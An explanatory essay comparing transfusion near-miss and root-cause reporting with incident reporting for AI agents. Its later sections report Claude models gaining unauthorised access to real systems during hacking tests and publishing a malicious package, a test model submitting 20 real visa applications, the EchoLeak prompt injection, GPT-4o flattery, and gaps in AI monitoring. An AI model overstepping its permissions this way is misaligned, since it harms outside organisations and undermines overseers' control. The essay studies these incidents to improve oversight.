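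Clinicians who suspect an error can also expose a swap. In 165 of the 2025 cases, the clinical team recognised the error and contacted the laboratory. In another case, a patient's blood count showed a severe shortage of every type of blood cell, which did not fit the previous results. A repeat test confirmed that the first sample had come from someone else, and staff rejected the transfusion sample taken at the same time. These checks only work if departments tell each other about suspected errors. In four cases, someone warned the haematology and biochemistry laboratories but not the transfusion laboratory.

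People can also explain a warning away. A midwife registered a pregnant woman under the hospital number of another patient with the same first name, surname and year of birth. When the woman gave her full date of birth, the midwife saw that it did not match the record. She assumed a clerk had made a mistake and changed the record, which removed a discrepancy that might have alerted the next person. The laboratory still caught the error, because the midwife had not changed the blood group on file.

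### What staff caught in 2025

SHOT received 1,370 near-miss reports for 2025, of which 992 were wrong blood in tube, the most in any year so far. The two main causes of these errors were failing to identify the patient properly (394 cases) and labelling the tube away from the patient (335). The other 378 reports included 129 errors in handling and storage, 105 cases in which the wrong component nearly reached a patient, and 65 in which the right blood was on its way to the right patient despite a serious mistake.

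Staff noticed four in five of the 992 errors while testing the sample or authorising the result, which is when they compare the new blood group with other records:

| When staff noticed the error | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the laboratory booked in the sample | 73 | 7% |
| After booking in, before testing | 42 | 4% |
| During testing | 329 | 33% |
| When authorising the result | 475 | 48% |
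| After testing | 49 | 5% |
| Other | 24 | 2% |

Clinicians made many of the 49 late discoveries while reading the results. The laboratory had missed these errors because both people had the same blood group or because it had no earlier sample from the patient.

Some hospitals scan the patient's wristband and print the label at the bedside, which prevents illegible handwriting and missing details. But staff can still choose the wrong person on a screen, and according to supplementary data from SHOT, they did so in 80 of the 2025 cases. The National Comparative Audit of Blood Transfusion's *2022 Audit of Blood Sample Collection & Labelling* (2022) compared four hospital sites that used only electronic labels and request forms with 21 that wrote everything by hand. The electronic sites rejected a smaller share of samples for labelling errors, but they reported 11 cases of wrong blood in tube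 in a month, against four at the handwritten sites, which handled twice as many samples. Six of the 11 came from a single site, so the comparison is too small to show that electronic labelling increases these errors. It does suggest that a legible, complete label can still be on the wrong patient's sample.

### The swaps nobody sees

A swap between two people of the same blood group is hard to detect because the test still shows the expected blood group. Blood group frequencies allow a rough estimate of how many such swaps go unnoticed.

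Suppose that the two people in a swap are a random pair. According to *Blood types*, a guide for British donors with figures from February 2026, about 50% of donors are group O, 36% are A, 11% are B and 3% are AB. The chance that two random people share a group is the sum of the squares:

0.50² + 0.36² + 0.11² + 0.03² ≈ 0.39

About 39% of swaps should therefore involve two people of the same ABO group. Hospitals gave both blood groups in 719 of the 992 reports, and the groups were the same in only 140 of these (19%). If the other 579, where the groups differed, make up 61% of all swaps, the total is about 950, and some 370 of them should be same-group swaps. Only 140 were reported, so around 230 are missing. If the 273 reports without blood groups followed the same pattern, about 320 would be missing for the year.

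This estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Patients have the same mix of groups as donors. This may be slightly off, but a match rate of 38% or 40% would only change the 230 to about 215 or 245.
- Swapped pairs are random. Mothers and their babies are an exception, and staff mixed up their samples in 48 of the 2025 cases. Relatives share a group more often than strangers do, so more of these swaps will stay hidden.
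- Staff detect and report every swap between people of different groups. They do not, because some patients have no earlier record. This makes the estimate too low.
- The 719 reports with known groups are typical of the rest.

If pairing is random, as the second assumption states, we would expect that 57% of the different-group swaps could have led to an ABO-incompatible red cell transfusion. In SHOT's table, 336 of the 579 (58%) could have.

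The laboratory also tests for RhD, so it can spot a swap between an O-positive and an O-negative patient. About 24% of random pairs match on both ABO and RhD. Another 15% share an ABO group but differ in RhD, and on the same arithmetic their swaps would produce about 144 detectable same-group cases. The actual figure was 140. The two figures are closer than they should be, because clinicians also noticed some swaps for reasons unrelated to blood group. Still, the comparison suggests that staff find very few swaps in which both patients have identical ABO and RhD results.

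In 336 of the 719 reports, or 47%, the patient could have received incompatible red cells. This overstates the share among all swaps, because incompatible swaps are easier to detect than harmless ones. Including the estimated undetected swaps lowers the share to about 35%, close to the usual estimate that one random mix-up in three produces an ABO mismatch. The undetected swaps are less dangerous, but each still involved a failure to identify a patient.

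Hospitals also fail to report some of the errors they do find. They told the National Comparative Audit of Blood Transfusion that they had formally investigated 92 cases of wrong blood in tube in October 2022. That rate would give about 1,100 cases a year, but SHOT received 890 reports for 2022. October may not have been typical, but the audit did not include every hospital, so the real gap could be wider. In the previous audit, in 2012, hospitals had found 99 cases in three months. According to the 2022 audit, the two-sample rule may have made these errors easier to find, and laboratories were handling far more samples by then. The rise is therefore poor evidence that staff had become more careless.

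### Whether near misses foretell accidents

The main argument for studying near misses is the common-cause hypothesis that near misses and accidents have the same causes and differ mainly in whether something stopped the error in time. If this is true, a hospital can use frequent, harmless events to learn how to prevent rare, deadly ones. Rosa and Narayan support this view with research from several industries. They argue that near misses often precede serious incidents and reveal weaknesses, such as poor staffing or confusing forms, that are hard to see from a handful of disasters.

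Near misses seem worth studying because they are far more common than accidents. Narayan and colleagues count 37 ABO-incompatible red cell transfusions from 2016 to 2025, and 2,949 near misses that could have led to one. That is about 80 near misses for every accident, and the accidents alone would provide fewer than four cases a year to study.

But most of the near misses began at a different step from the accidents. Of the 44 incompatible red cell transfusions from 2015 to 2025, 37 began when somebody collected the wrong unit or gave it to the wrong patient. (This is a different group from the 37 accidents since 2016.) Only four began with the sample. The near misses are overwhelmingly sampling errors. Those in 2025 were 336 cases of wrong blood in tube, 17 errors at collection or at the bedside, and three in the laboratory.

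If 2025 was a typical year, about 900 dangerous near misses occur at sampling for every accident that begins there, compared with about five at collection and administration. A near miss late in the process is therefore a much stronger warning than an early one.

One reason is that the laboratory can still catch a sampling error, but only the final check can catch a wrong bag at the bedside. In one of SHOT's cases from 2025, a distracted porter collecting blood for a group B patient took group A red cells meant for another patient with the same name. The nurses compared the date of birth and identification number with the wristband and sent the bag back. If they had skipped that check, as staff often do in the accidents, nothing else would have stopped the transfusion.

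Differences in reporting may explain part of the gap. A laboratory that finds two different blood groups for one patient has to resolve the conflict and will normally leave a record, but a nurse who notices the wrong name on a bag can return it without reporting the error. Nobody knows how often this happens, so the true ratio at the bedside could be well above five to one.

The common-cause hypothesis holds better when causes are defined broadly. Most of the sampling errors and most of the accidents involve a failure to check a patient's identity, so a hospital that got its staff to ask every patient's name every time would probably have fewer of both. More specific remedies for one do not prevent the other. For example, a second blood sample can expose a mislabelled tube, but it cannot stop a porter from taking the wrong bag out of the refrigerator.

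Near misses are most useful for preventing accidents when they occur at the same step as the accidents. Rosa and Narayan describe a porter who used an electronic collection system and brought a unit of blood meant for another patient with the same surname. Ward staff caught the error. The investigation of this single near miss found that the system was unfit for its purpose, a weakness that could have led directly to an accident. The hospital then told porters not to collect blood without the patient's full details.

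Rosa and Narayan argue that structured near-miss reporting reduces transfusion errors. They cite MERS-TM, a transfusion reporting system that recorded 819 events in 19 months. Near misses were five times as common as errors that reached a patient, and staff intercepted 68% of errors before the laboratory issued any blood. Hospitals can use these figures to see where staff catch mistakes and whether a particular error becomes rarer after a change, but the figures do not show that hospitals with such a system had fewer accidents than those without one. In Britain, the accidents are too rare for year-to-year changes to show whether reporting reduces them.

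### Two readings of the no-harm share

SHOT also tracks the share of reported errors that did no harm. It counts near misses and "right blood right patient" errors as harmless, and all other errors as potentially harmful. The harmless share fell from 57.4% in 2018 to 49.6% in 2025, the lowest since at least 2010.

Narayan and colleagues read this as a sign that the barriers are getting weaker and more mistakes are reaching patients. They argue that staff in a healthy system catch most errors early, so a high share of reports of harmless errors is good news.

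The other possibility is that the mix of reports has changed. The number of harmless errors hardly moved, from 1,667 in 2018 to 1,665 in 2025, while potentially harmful ones rose from 1,238 to 1,694. The harmless share therefore fell entirely because the second group grew. Some errors in that group, such as delays, have almost no near-miss equivalent. For 2025, hospitals reported 308 delayed transfusions and one near miss involving a delay. If hospitals get better at reporting delays, the harmless share falls even though no check has failed.

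The share can also fall because safety has improved. Near misses involving anti-D injections dropped from 40 in 2024 to 19 in 2025, and those in the "right blood right patient" category dropped from 125 to 65. Staff may have made fewer of these mistakes, which would be progress even though it lowers the share of harmless reports, or they may have made just as many and caught fewer, which would be a warning. Hughes and Poles are therefore cautious and want to see whether harmful events also decline.

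The rise of more than a third in reports of potentially harmful events is worrying whether the cause is weaker checks or more errors, but the overall percentage doesn't show which is responsible. A better measure would compare how many errors of one type staff caught and missed at one step, ideally using an audit to find the cases that nobody reported.

### What would count as a near miss for an AI agent

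The definitions of control incidents and near misses that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 provide a starting point for AI. The dividing line is whether an agent's uninstructed action actually compromised its operator's limits or oversight, or only came close. Applied to some ordinary cases, the definitions give the following results:

| What happens | Likely classification |
|---|---|
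| An agent tries to delete records outside its task, and a permission check stops it | Near miss |
| A monitor flags an unauthorised data transfer and blocks it | Near miss |
| A monitor flags the same transfer after the data has left | Incident |
| A person cancels an unauthorised payment that the agent has prepared but not sent | Near miss |
| A person restores important files that the agent has deleted without authorisation | Incident, even though the files are back |
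| An agent tries to delete records because an attacker has planted an instruction, and a permission check stops it | Neither, because the agencies treat the action as instructed |

A person can step in before or after an agent's action takes effect, and the two cases are easy to confuse. Cancelling a payment before it goes out is a near miss, like sending back the wrong bag of blood before it is transfused. Restoring deleted files is more like treating a patient who has already received the wrong blood, because the deletion took effect. A quick repair may make the incident less severe, but the event still doesn't count as a near miss.

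A transfusion error stops being a near miss when the blood starts to flow. The line is less clear for an AI agent, which may take hundreds of actions in one task and get past one control before another stops it. Suppose an agent breaks out of its test environment and then fails to log in to another company's server. This is a near miss for the other company but already an incident for the operator, because the agent has defeated a control. A reporting form would have to record which barriers failed and which one held.

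Reporting schemes also need a threshold for which blocked actions count as near misses. Agents routinely try to open files they have no permission to read, then move on. Most of these attempts carry no foreseeable risk of significant consequences, and collecting them all would reveal little. The agencies recommend that each organisation set its own indicators, criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses, and they list severity scoring among the areas that need more work. Until there is a common scale, a company that reports 10,000 near misses may just have a lower threshold than one that reports ten.

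The figures would also have the same bias as those for transfusion. A permission system can record every action it refuses, just as a laboratory records every conflict between two blood groups, but it records nothing unusual when an agent misuses access it legitimately has. A developer that studied only refused actions might learn much about the barriers that already work but little about where the next accident will start. Near misses that only the last barrier stopped deserve more attention than they would get based on their numbers alone.

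### An independent record to compare with

The tubes in Rosa and Narayan's case agreed with their labels and with each other. The error was discovered only because the laboratory had a record that did not depend on the doctor who made the mistake. Monitoring an AI agent poses the same problem. If an agent reports that it completed a task within its limits, a monitor that reads only that report cannot check whether it is true. The monitor also needs the original instructions, the list of permissions, or a separate system's log of the files and websites the agent used. Independent records would matter even if agents never tried to conceal anything, because an agent can be wrong about where it is or what it is allowed to do.

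Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases of this kind, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. The instructions were like a wrong blood group on file, and anyone who relied on them would have mistaken a real attack for an exercise. A log of outgoing network traffic could have revealed the connection regardless of what the model or its testers believed. The federal agencies recommend routing any network access an agent needs through a monitored gateway, which would produce such a log.

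Anthropic already had transcripts of the tests, but searched them for escapes only when prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of break-ins by its own models. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's first disclosure. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. In one, a model got into a production database. In another, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded.

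The first scan missed a fourth incident, from January, because it did not include all the tests with internet access. Anthropic came across the missing transcripts in August while preparing records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The evidence had been on file for months, but nobody had compared it with anything. A hospital can discover an old sampling error in a similar way, when it takes a new sample.

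### What automated screening adds

Software can search far more records than people can. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic screened roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. No haemovigilance scheme could re-examine past transfusions on this scale, because hospitals do not keep a full record of what was said and done at each bedside.

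The search has two limits. The first stage could find only cases that left the signs it was looking for. Anthropic chose those signs after it knew what the four incidents looked like, so finding those incidents again is weak evidence that the search could find others. In the second stage, one Claude model judged the conduct of others. Models from the same developer may overlook the same things, just as two blood samples drawn through the same needle share the same mistake. The first stage partly guards against this, because finding an IP address in a transcript does not depend on a model's judgment.

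The same weakness affects live monitoring. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October 2026 that AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports his statement and adds that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred that summer. That number is a guess, and the search of Anthropic's records does not support it for that company. But the researchers would not consider it possible if they had much confidence in the monitoring. The federal guidance warns against relying on AI monitors alone.

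Sidhu and colleagues describe how companies layer their automated monitoring. Fast filters check what goes into and comes out of a model as people use it. Slower, more thorough classifiers then examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs look for patterns that both missed. Only a check that runs before an action takes effect can turn an error into a near miss. The slower layers find incidents that have already happened and near misses that nobody noticed at the time. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although collecting them is a normal part of detection in other high-risk industries.

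*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) has the best figures on what automated monitors miss. It compares incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024 with incidents in the company's other cloud services. People, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the AI incidents and 13.7% of the others, and monitors found the rest.

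One explanation is that the AI services were new. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools that were designed for other kinds of software and measure things like response times and failed requests. One monitor in the study raised an alarm when more than 4% of requests had failed in the past hour. It would count a prompt but nonsensical answer as a success. The person reading the answer can compare it with what they asked for and what they know, as a doctor does with an implausible blood count. Chen and colleagues found that users often reported the incidents in which a model gave invalid answers.

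The monitors for AI services also raised more false alarms, 11.0% compared with 3.8% for other services. Making a monitor more sensitive usually reduces misses but increases false alarms. These monitors had more of both, so adjusting the threshold would not have been enough. They needed better information about what the model was supposed to do.

The study is a limited guide to near misses because most of its incidents were slow or failed services, and it ended before agents were widely used. A newer monitor that reads a model's actions could catch things that a count of failed requests cannot. Even so, the 38.3% is a good reason to give users and outsiders an easy way to report what they see. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that organisations set up channels for affected outsiders to report control incidents. Both monitoring and reporting are still unfinished. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident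 Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists monitoring, evidence collection and the sharing of incident information as future work. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's term for AI.

The estimate of 230 unseen blood swaps was possible only because blood groups vary in a known way. AI developers can also estimate missed cases by a method hospitals lack, which is to stage forbidden actions in a safe environment and count how many their monitors catch. The agencies already recommend testing controls with both people and AI systems before relying on them. A developer's estimate of missed cases would be too low if the staged actions were easier to spot than real ones.

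## How causes are classified

When the wrong blood reaches a patient's bedside, the hospital has to find out why to prevent it from happening again. Such errors rarely have a single cause, so investigators need a way to record several causes for one event and compare them with the causes of other events. In the 1990s, two American specialists, Harold Kaplan and James Battles, developed such a method for transfusion services with Tjerk van der Schaaf, a Dutch researcher who had studied near misses in chemical plants. Their Medical Event Reporting System for Transfusion Medicine (MERS-TM) combines a diagram of what led to an error with a set of codes for the causes.

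### Drawing a causal tree

The investigator writes the event at the top of a page and asks what directly led to it. The investigator writes each answer on a branch below and asks the same question about it. Two causes are placed side by side if the event would not have happened without both. A branch ends when the investigator has no more facts or when the hospital cannot influence the next cause. The causes at the ends of the branches are the root causes.

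The tree for a near miss also has a recovery side, which shows how somebody stopped the error. The investigator records whether the recovery was planned, as with a compulsory check, or lucky, as when a passing doctor recognises the patient. A hospital that counts lucky recoveries as working barriers will overestimate its safety.

Hughes and Poles give enough detail to draw a tree for the porter who collected blood meant for another patient with the same name:

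Event: group A red cells reached the bedside of a group B patient.

- What went wrong
  - The porter took the wrong unit from the refrigerator
    - Two patients had the same first name and surname
    - The porter did not check the other details properly
      - A colleague distracted the porter
      - The porter had a backlog of tasks
        - The previous shift had dealt with a long-running major haemorrhage
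- What stopped it
  - Nurses compared the unit with the patient's wristband
    - The date of birth and the identification number did not match
    - The nurses called the laboratory and returned the unit

The investigator then gives each root cause a code from the Eindhoven classification, which takes its name from van der Schaaf's university. The codes fall into four groups:

| Group | Typical causes |
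|---|---|
| Technical | Poorly designed equipment, software or forms; faulty construction or materials |
| Organisational | Missing or unclear procedures; knowledge that nobody passed on; management priorities; workplace culture |
| Human | Wrong reasoning in an unfamiliar situation; a skipped or misapplied rule; a slip |
| Other | Characteristics of the patient; causes that fit nowhere else |

Coders consider the groups in this order, so they have to rule out technical and organisational causes before they code a cause as human. The order is a safeguard because human error is usually the easiest cause to see.

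In the porter's case, the shared name is a characteristic of the patients, the incomplete check is a human failure to follow a rule, and the backlog is organisational if managers could have brought in more staff. The distraction is harder to code because it could be a simple slip, or an organisational cause if colleagues routinely interrupt porters at the refrigerator. This one near miss therefore has causes from at least three groups. A database with only one field for the cause would probably record just the porter's mistake.

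### What hospitals found

In *Identification and Classification of the Causes of Events in Transfusion Medicine*, Kaplan, Battles, van der Schaaf and colleagues (1998) coded 46% of the first 503 causes as human, 27% as technical and 27% as organisational. Van der Schaaf's scheme had produced a similar distribution in the petrochemical industry, which suggests that people in very different workplaces fail for similar reasons.

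These percentages depend on how far the investigators pursued each branch. If they had stopped after one step, they would have missed many of the organisational causes. The percentages may also depend on who investigates, since two people given only the event may draw different trees and so have different causes to code. A fair test of agreement would start with the event, because coders given the same finished tree can disagree only about the codes.

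*Reporting of Near-Miss Events for Transfusion Medicine* (Callum et al., 2001) describes a trial of the system in a Toronto hospital, which recorded 819 events in 19 months. Two leading members of the reporting team were on leave for six of those months, and the number of reported errors fell by half. A system that depends on skilled investigators can lose much of its data when they are away.

*Hospital-Based Transfusion Error Tracking from 2005 to 2010* (Maskens and colleagues, 2014) used a related Canadian system and covered 15,134 errors at a large teaching hospital. Only 23 harmed a patient, and 21 of those involved giving blood inappropriately. The most common serious error on the wards, however, was mislabelling samples. A hospital would therefore start with sample labels if it ranked its problems by frequency, but with doctors' decisions to transfuse if it ranked them by actual harm.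 Both studies mainly sorted errors by where they happened and how serious they were. That helps a hospital decide which errors to investigate, but staff still have to draw the trees to find out why the errors happened.

### SHOT's questions about causes

SHOT receives too many reports for its staff to draw a tree for each one. Since 2016, it has asked the people who report errors to complete a Human Factors Investigation Tool. "Human factors" is the study of how people interact with their equipment, colleagues and working conditions. The tool lists possible contributory factors in five groups: situational, communication and culture, local working conditions, organisational, and external. A reporter can select several factors for one error.

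Milser and Watt, in *Human Factors and Ergonomics (HFE) in SHOT Error Incidents*, analysed the answers for all 3,358 errors reported for 2025. Reporters cited a mismatch between workload and staffing in 33.3% of cases, gaps in staff knowledge in 29.5%, and organisational pressures in 17.4%.

The near misses have a similar profile. Hughes and Poles found a workload mismatch in 122 of the 378 near misses that did not involve wrong blood in tube, and knowledge gaps in 120, or about 32% each. In the other 2,980 error reports, the shares were 33% and 29%. This broadly supports the common-cause hypothesis, but the comparison is rough because the larger group includes the 992 mislabelled samples, which were also near misses.

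An investigator can at least ask how a backlog led to a single mistake, but it is harder to say whether understaffing caused a third of the errors. If a third of all shifts are understaffed, a third of errors would occur on those shifts even if staffing had no effect. To measure the effect, a hospital would need to know how often staff were just as overstretched when nothing went wrong, and error reports don't include that information.

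The causes hospitals report also depend on the questions they are asked. Hospitals cited fatigue in only 31 of the 992 wrong-blood-in-tube cases. Milser and Watt consider fatigue an under-recognised risk, and SHOT plans to give it its own question when it next reviews the tool. Any later rise in reported fatigue may only reflect the new question.

### Why SHOT stopped scoring causes

SHOT originally asked reporters to score each factor they selected, to show which causes mattered most. An analysis that SHOT published with its 2022 report compared each factor's share of the total score with how often reporters had selected it. The two sets of percentages were almost identical, so the extra work of scoring produced hardly any new information. SHOT dropped the scores in January 2023.

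The one exception was in 2021, when a question about individual staff factors accounted for 14.2% of the total score but only 11.6% of the selections. Reporters were giving extra weight to the person involved. SHOT reworded the question for 2022 to suggest system-level staff factors, and the difference nearly disappeared, with the question accounting for 9.4% of the score and 9.1% of the selections. The question's total score fell by 35%, from 5,881 to 3,836, although there were almost 350 more cases.

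SHOT thinks the fall may reflect a growing understanding that looking for causes in the system is more effective than blaming individuals. The new wording is a simpler explanation, because it steered reporters towards the answer SHOT preferred. The change in wording may well have been an improvement, since the old question seems to have encouraged blame. But the fall does not show that hospitals were investigating errors any differently.

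### The trouble with "human error"

One of Milser and Watt's cases shows why they object to investigations that conclude "human error". A patient came to an emergency department with suspected bleeding. A rapid test showed that haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red cells, was very low at 64 g/L. Staff gave the patient two units of red cells and two of plasma. A repeat test on the ward showed 155 g/L, a far larger rise than two units of red cells could explain, so the first sample had almost certainly come from someone else.

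"Human error" would be an accurate classification, since somebody had made a mistake, but it would end the investigation at the immediate cause. The department was overcrowded, with patients in corridors, frequent interruptions and tired staff, and it already had a known trend of sampling errors. Another doctor in the same conditions could easily have made the same mistake, which Milser and Watt attribute to "predictable human limitations within a pressured system". The hospital responded mainly with more staff training, which would do little to reduce overcrowding or fatigue.

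The Eindhoven classification also has a human group, which is compatible with the objection to recording "human error" as the single final cause. A human code identifies one root cause among several and distinguishes a slip from a skipped check or a lack of knowledge. Recording only "human error" leaves out the other root causes and the kind of mistake. An investigator who selects "workload" on a form and stops there has explained little more than one who writes "human error", because somebody still needs to ask why there were too few staff.

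The Blood Safety and Quality Regulations 2005 list human error as a category. The category comes from the annual reporting form in an EU directive of that year, which sorted serious adverse events into product defects, equipment failures, human errors and others. The regulations brought that form into British law, so removing the category would require a change in the law, which Milser and Watt do not expect soon. SHOT and the MHRA accept the category on the form but encourage reporters to look for the causes of the error.

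### A test model applies for visas

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filled in real forms on a government website during testing. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model's task was to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When that copy did not load, the model went to the State Department's own website and sent in the genuine form instead.

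*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) gives more detail from a State Department official. The model submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through a public form. All 20 were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. Nobody had broken into the department's systems. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and contacted the department on 8 October.

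People classified the event differently from the start. The White House's task force on AI referred to "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) put such cases in a category where a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website "when it should not have". The word "fraudulent" implies intent to deceive, which the published facts do not establish. Anthropic's wording is the better starting point for an investigation because it describes the action and leaves the cause open.

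### AI schemes for causes and for harms

Sidhu and colleagues divide the existing classification schemes for AI incidents into those that describe why an incident happened and those that describe what harm it did. The goals, methods and failures taxonomy is in the first group. For each incident, it records what the system was for, what technology it used and what technical failure led to the problem. Coders mark each label as "known" or "potential", a simple counterpart to the imputability grades in transfusion.

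The causal taxonomy in the AI Risk Repository of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses three much broader criteria: whether a human or an AI caused the problem, whether it was intentional, and when it happened. A separate MIT taxonomy sorts risks into seven domains, such as privacy, with 24 subdomains. CSET's harm framework separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, and harm that has occurred from harm that may still occur.

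Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, proposed a framework for causes that is closer to the one used in transfusion. They borrowed from human-factors methods, which trace a chain of causes from an organisation's practices to an individual's mistake. Their framework has three groups:

- System factors are the same wherever people use the agent. They include its training, its standing instructions from the developer, and the ordinary software that connects the model to its tools.
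- Contextual factors belong to a particular occasion, such as an ambiguous task, a broken tool or a web page containing malicious instructions.
- Cognitive errors are visible failures in how the agent handled the task. It may have overlooked information, misunderstood it, made a bad decision or carried out a good decision badly.

The last group helps an investigator describe what the agent did and decide what to look for next. Ezell and colleagues stress that it does not imply the agent has a human-like mind.

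Applied to the visa case, the schemes give very different records:

| Scheme | What it classifies | The visa case |
|---|---|---|
| Goals, methods and failures | Technical causes | Filling in forms with a language-model agent; any technical cause would be only "potential" |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Causes | An AI acted during testing; intention is debatable |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Harms and risks | Probably a failure of AI system safety |
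| CSET harm framework | Harms | No clear tangible harm |
| Agent-incident framework | Causes | A broken practice form, access to the live website and the model's choice to submit |

Only the last row suggests anything a developer could change. The harm schemes can show whether financial losses or injuries are becoming more common across thousands of incidents, but two incidents with the same harm can need different remedies. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents involving the same type of self-driving vehicle, one after the vehicle braked unexpectedly and the other after it misidentified a stop sign. A scheme without enough context could classify both as the same kind of collision.

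Sidhu and colleagues see no problem in having several schemes, since a database can use more than one. The AI Incident Database uses several, but its volunteers and researchers have not applied any of them to the whole collection. Categories based on technology also become outdated quickly. A scheme designed before the current type of language model existed would now place most incidents under "other".

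### Whether two people would choose the same code

There is little evidence on whether reviewers agree about the causes of AI failures. In *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) tested a scheme for reviewing the mistakes of AI tools in healthcare. Reviewers record the trigger, the mechanism, the effect on the patient's care and the corrective action. In one case, a patient's records were incomplete, and the AI tool relied on an outside source that wrongly listed methotrexate as a daily medicine. Confusing daily and weekly doses of this drug is dangerous. Two clinicians classified five such cases on all four points and agreed every time.

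The two raters agreed on all 20 judgments, but the test was easy. The cases were illustrations in which the relevant mistake was fairly clear, and the raters' initials match those of two of the paper's authors, who presumably knew how they meant the categories to work. Even if the 20 judgments had been independent, the result would be compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 14%. The uncertainty is greater because each case received four judgments, which are not independent of each other. In a stronger test, outsiders would work out the mechanism from the raw records of real incidents.

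### The same tree for the visa applications

A causal tree puts the facts of the visa case in the same form as the porter's near miss:

Event: 20 incomplete visa applications reached the State Department's live website.

- What went wrong
  - The practice form did not load
    - Anthropic has not published the reason
  - The test allowed the model to reach the real form
    - The model had access to the live web
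  - The model submitted the real form
    - It may have had no clear instruction for a broken practice form
    - It may have failed to recognise the real form, or recognised it and gone ahead
      - Something in its training may have favoured finishing the task over stopping
  - Nobody discovered the May application before August
- What limited the damage
  - The department did not process the applications

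In both events, the wrong object was within reach and looked like the right one. The porter took a different unit with the same name on it, and the model used the real form when it needed a practice one.

The recovery sides are very different. The nurses' check was a planned barrier, and it worked before the blood reached the patient. Anthropic had no barrier that stopped the model from submitting the form. The published accounts do not explain why the department ignored the applications. It may have done so because they were incomplete, in which case Anthropic was lucky.

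The branch about May is easy to overlook because only the model did anything wrong that day. But Anthropic could have prevented the other 19 applications if it had discovered the first one and closed off the live site. Its delay in doing so is a cause of those 19, though not of the first.

The Eindhoven codes cover most of the causes in the tree. The broken practice form is a technical cause, and the decision to allow live web access during such a test is an organisational one. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off that access for its internal evaluations. But the model's choice to submit the form does not fit any of the four groups well. Coding it as a technical design fault would suggest that an engineer could find the defective part, and coding it as human would suggest that the model was managed, scheduled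 and trained like a member of staff. The framework from Ezell and colleagues fits better here, and it separates errors that would call for different remedies. If the model did not notice that the site was real, it made an error of observation. If it noticed but thought the real form was an acceptable substitute, it misunderstood the task. If it understood the difference and submitted the form anyway, the error was in its decision.

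### Where the branch into the model ends

Some of the gaps in this tree exist only for outsiders. Anthropic presumably knows what instructions the model had and may know why the practice form failed. It withheld some details, partly because the affected organisations asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Outsiders often lack the information to identify all of an incident's causes. In 2025, researchers reported EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed hidden instructions in an email to make the assistant reveal private information. Ezell and colleagues could classify the malicious email as a contextual factor and the failure to filter it as a system factor. But they could not tell from public information whether the assistant had misidentified the instructions as a genuine request or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway.

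Even a developer with every record can fail to determine why a model acted as it did. Models often write out their reasoning before they act, so that reasoning is a natural place to look for a cause. Anthropic learned the limits of this evidence after its models carried out four break-ins during hacking tests. In July 2026, it said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September, after a longer investigation, it said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

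One experiment explains the change of mind. The researchers showed each computer output that the model Claude Mythos 5 had seen during its incident to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence in its written reasoning for only 1% of its actions. It could recognise a real system but mostly failed to do so in the middle of its task.

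The researchers also used tools that translate the model's internal activity into words. The results weakly suggested that the model had doubts it did not write down. But the tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic did not treat this evidence as decisive.

The next question down the tree is why training produced a model that reasoned this way. Anthropic searched its training data and earlier models and could not find a single root cause. It found that such reasoning had not become more common during training, so the training tasks did not seem to reward it directly. OpenAI had a similar difficulty in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI suspected that several changes had together caused the problem, although each had looked beneficial on its own.

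A hospital cannot observe what a porter was thinking either, but it rarely needs to. Most people become less careful when they are tired or interrupted, so an investigator can explain the mistake well enough to prevent another. Developers do not yet have such general knowledge about their models, and a finding about one version may not apply to the next, so for now the visa tree has to end with a guess about training.

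### Replaying the model

Every link in a causal tree depends on a claim about what would have happened otherwise, for example that the porter would have checked the unit properly if not distracted. A hospital can support this claim with experience from similar cases, but it cannot rerun the event without the distraction. A drill would not recreate the original conditions, because the porter would remember the mistake.

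An AI developer can come much closer to rerunning an incident. It can take the record of the incident, cut it off just before the important action, change one detail and let the same model continue with no memory of what it did the first time. Because a model's output is partly random, the developer repeats this many times and counts how often the action recurs, to measure how much a suspected cause matters.

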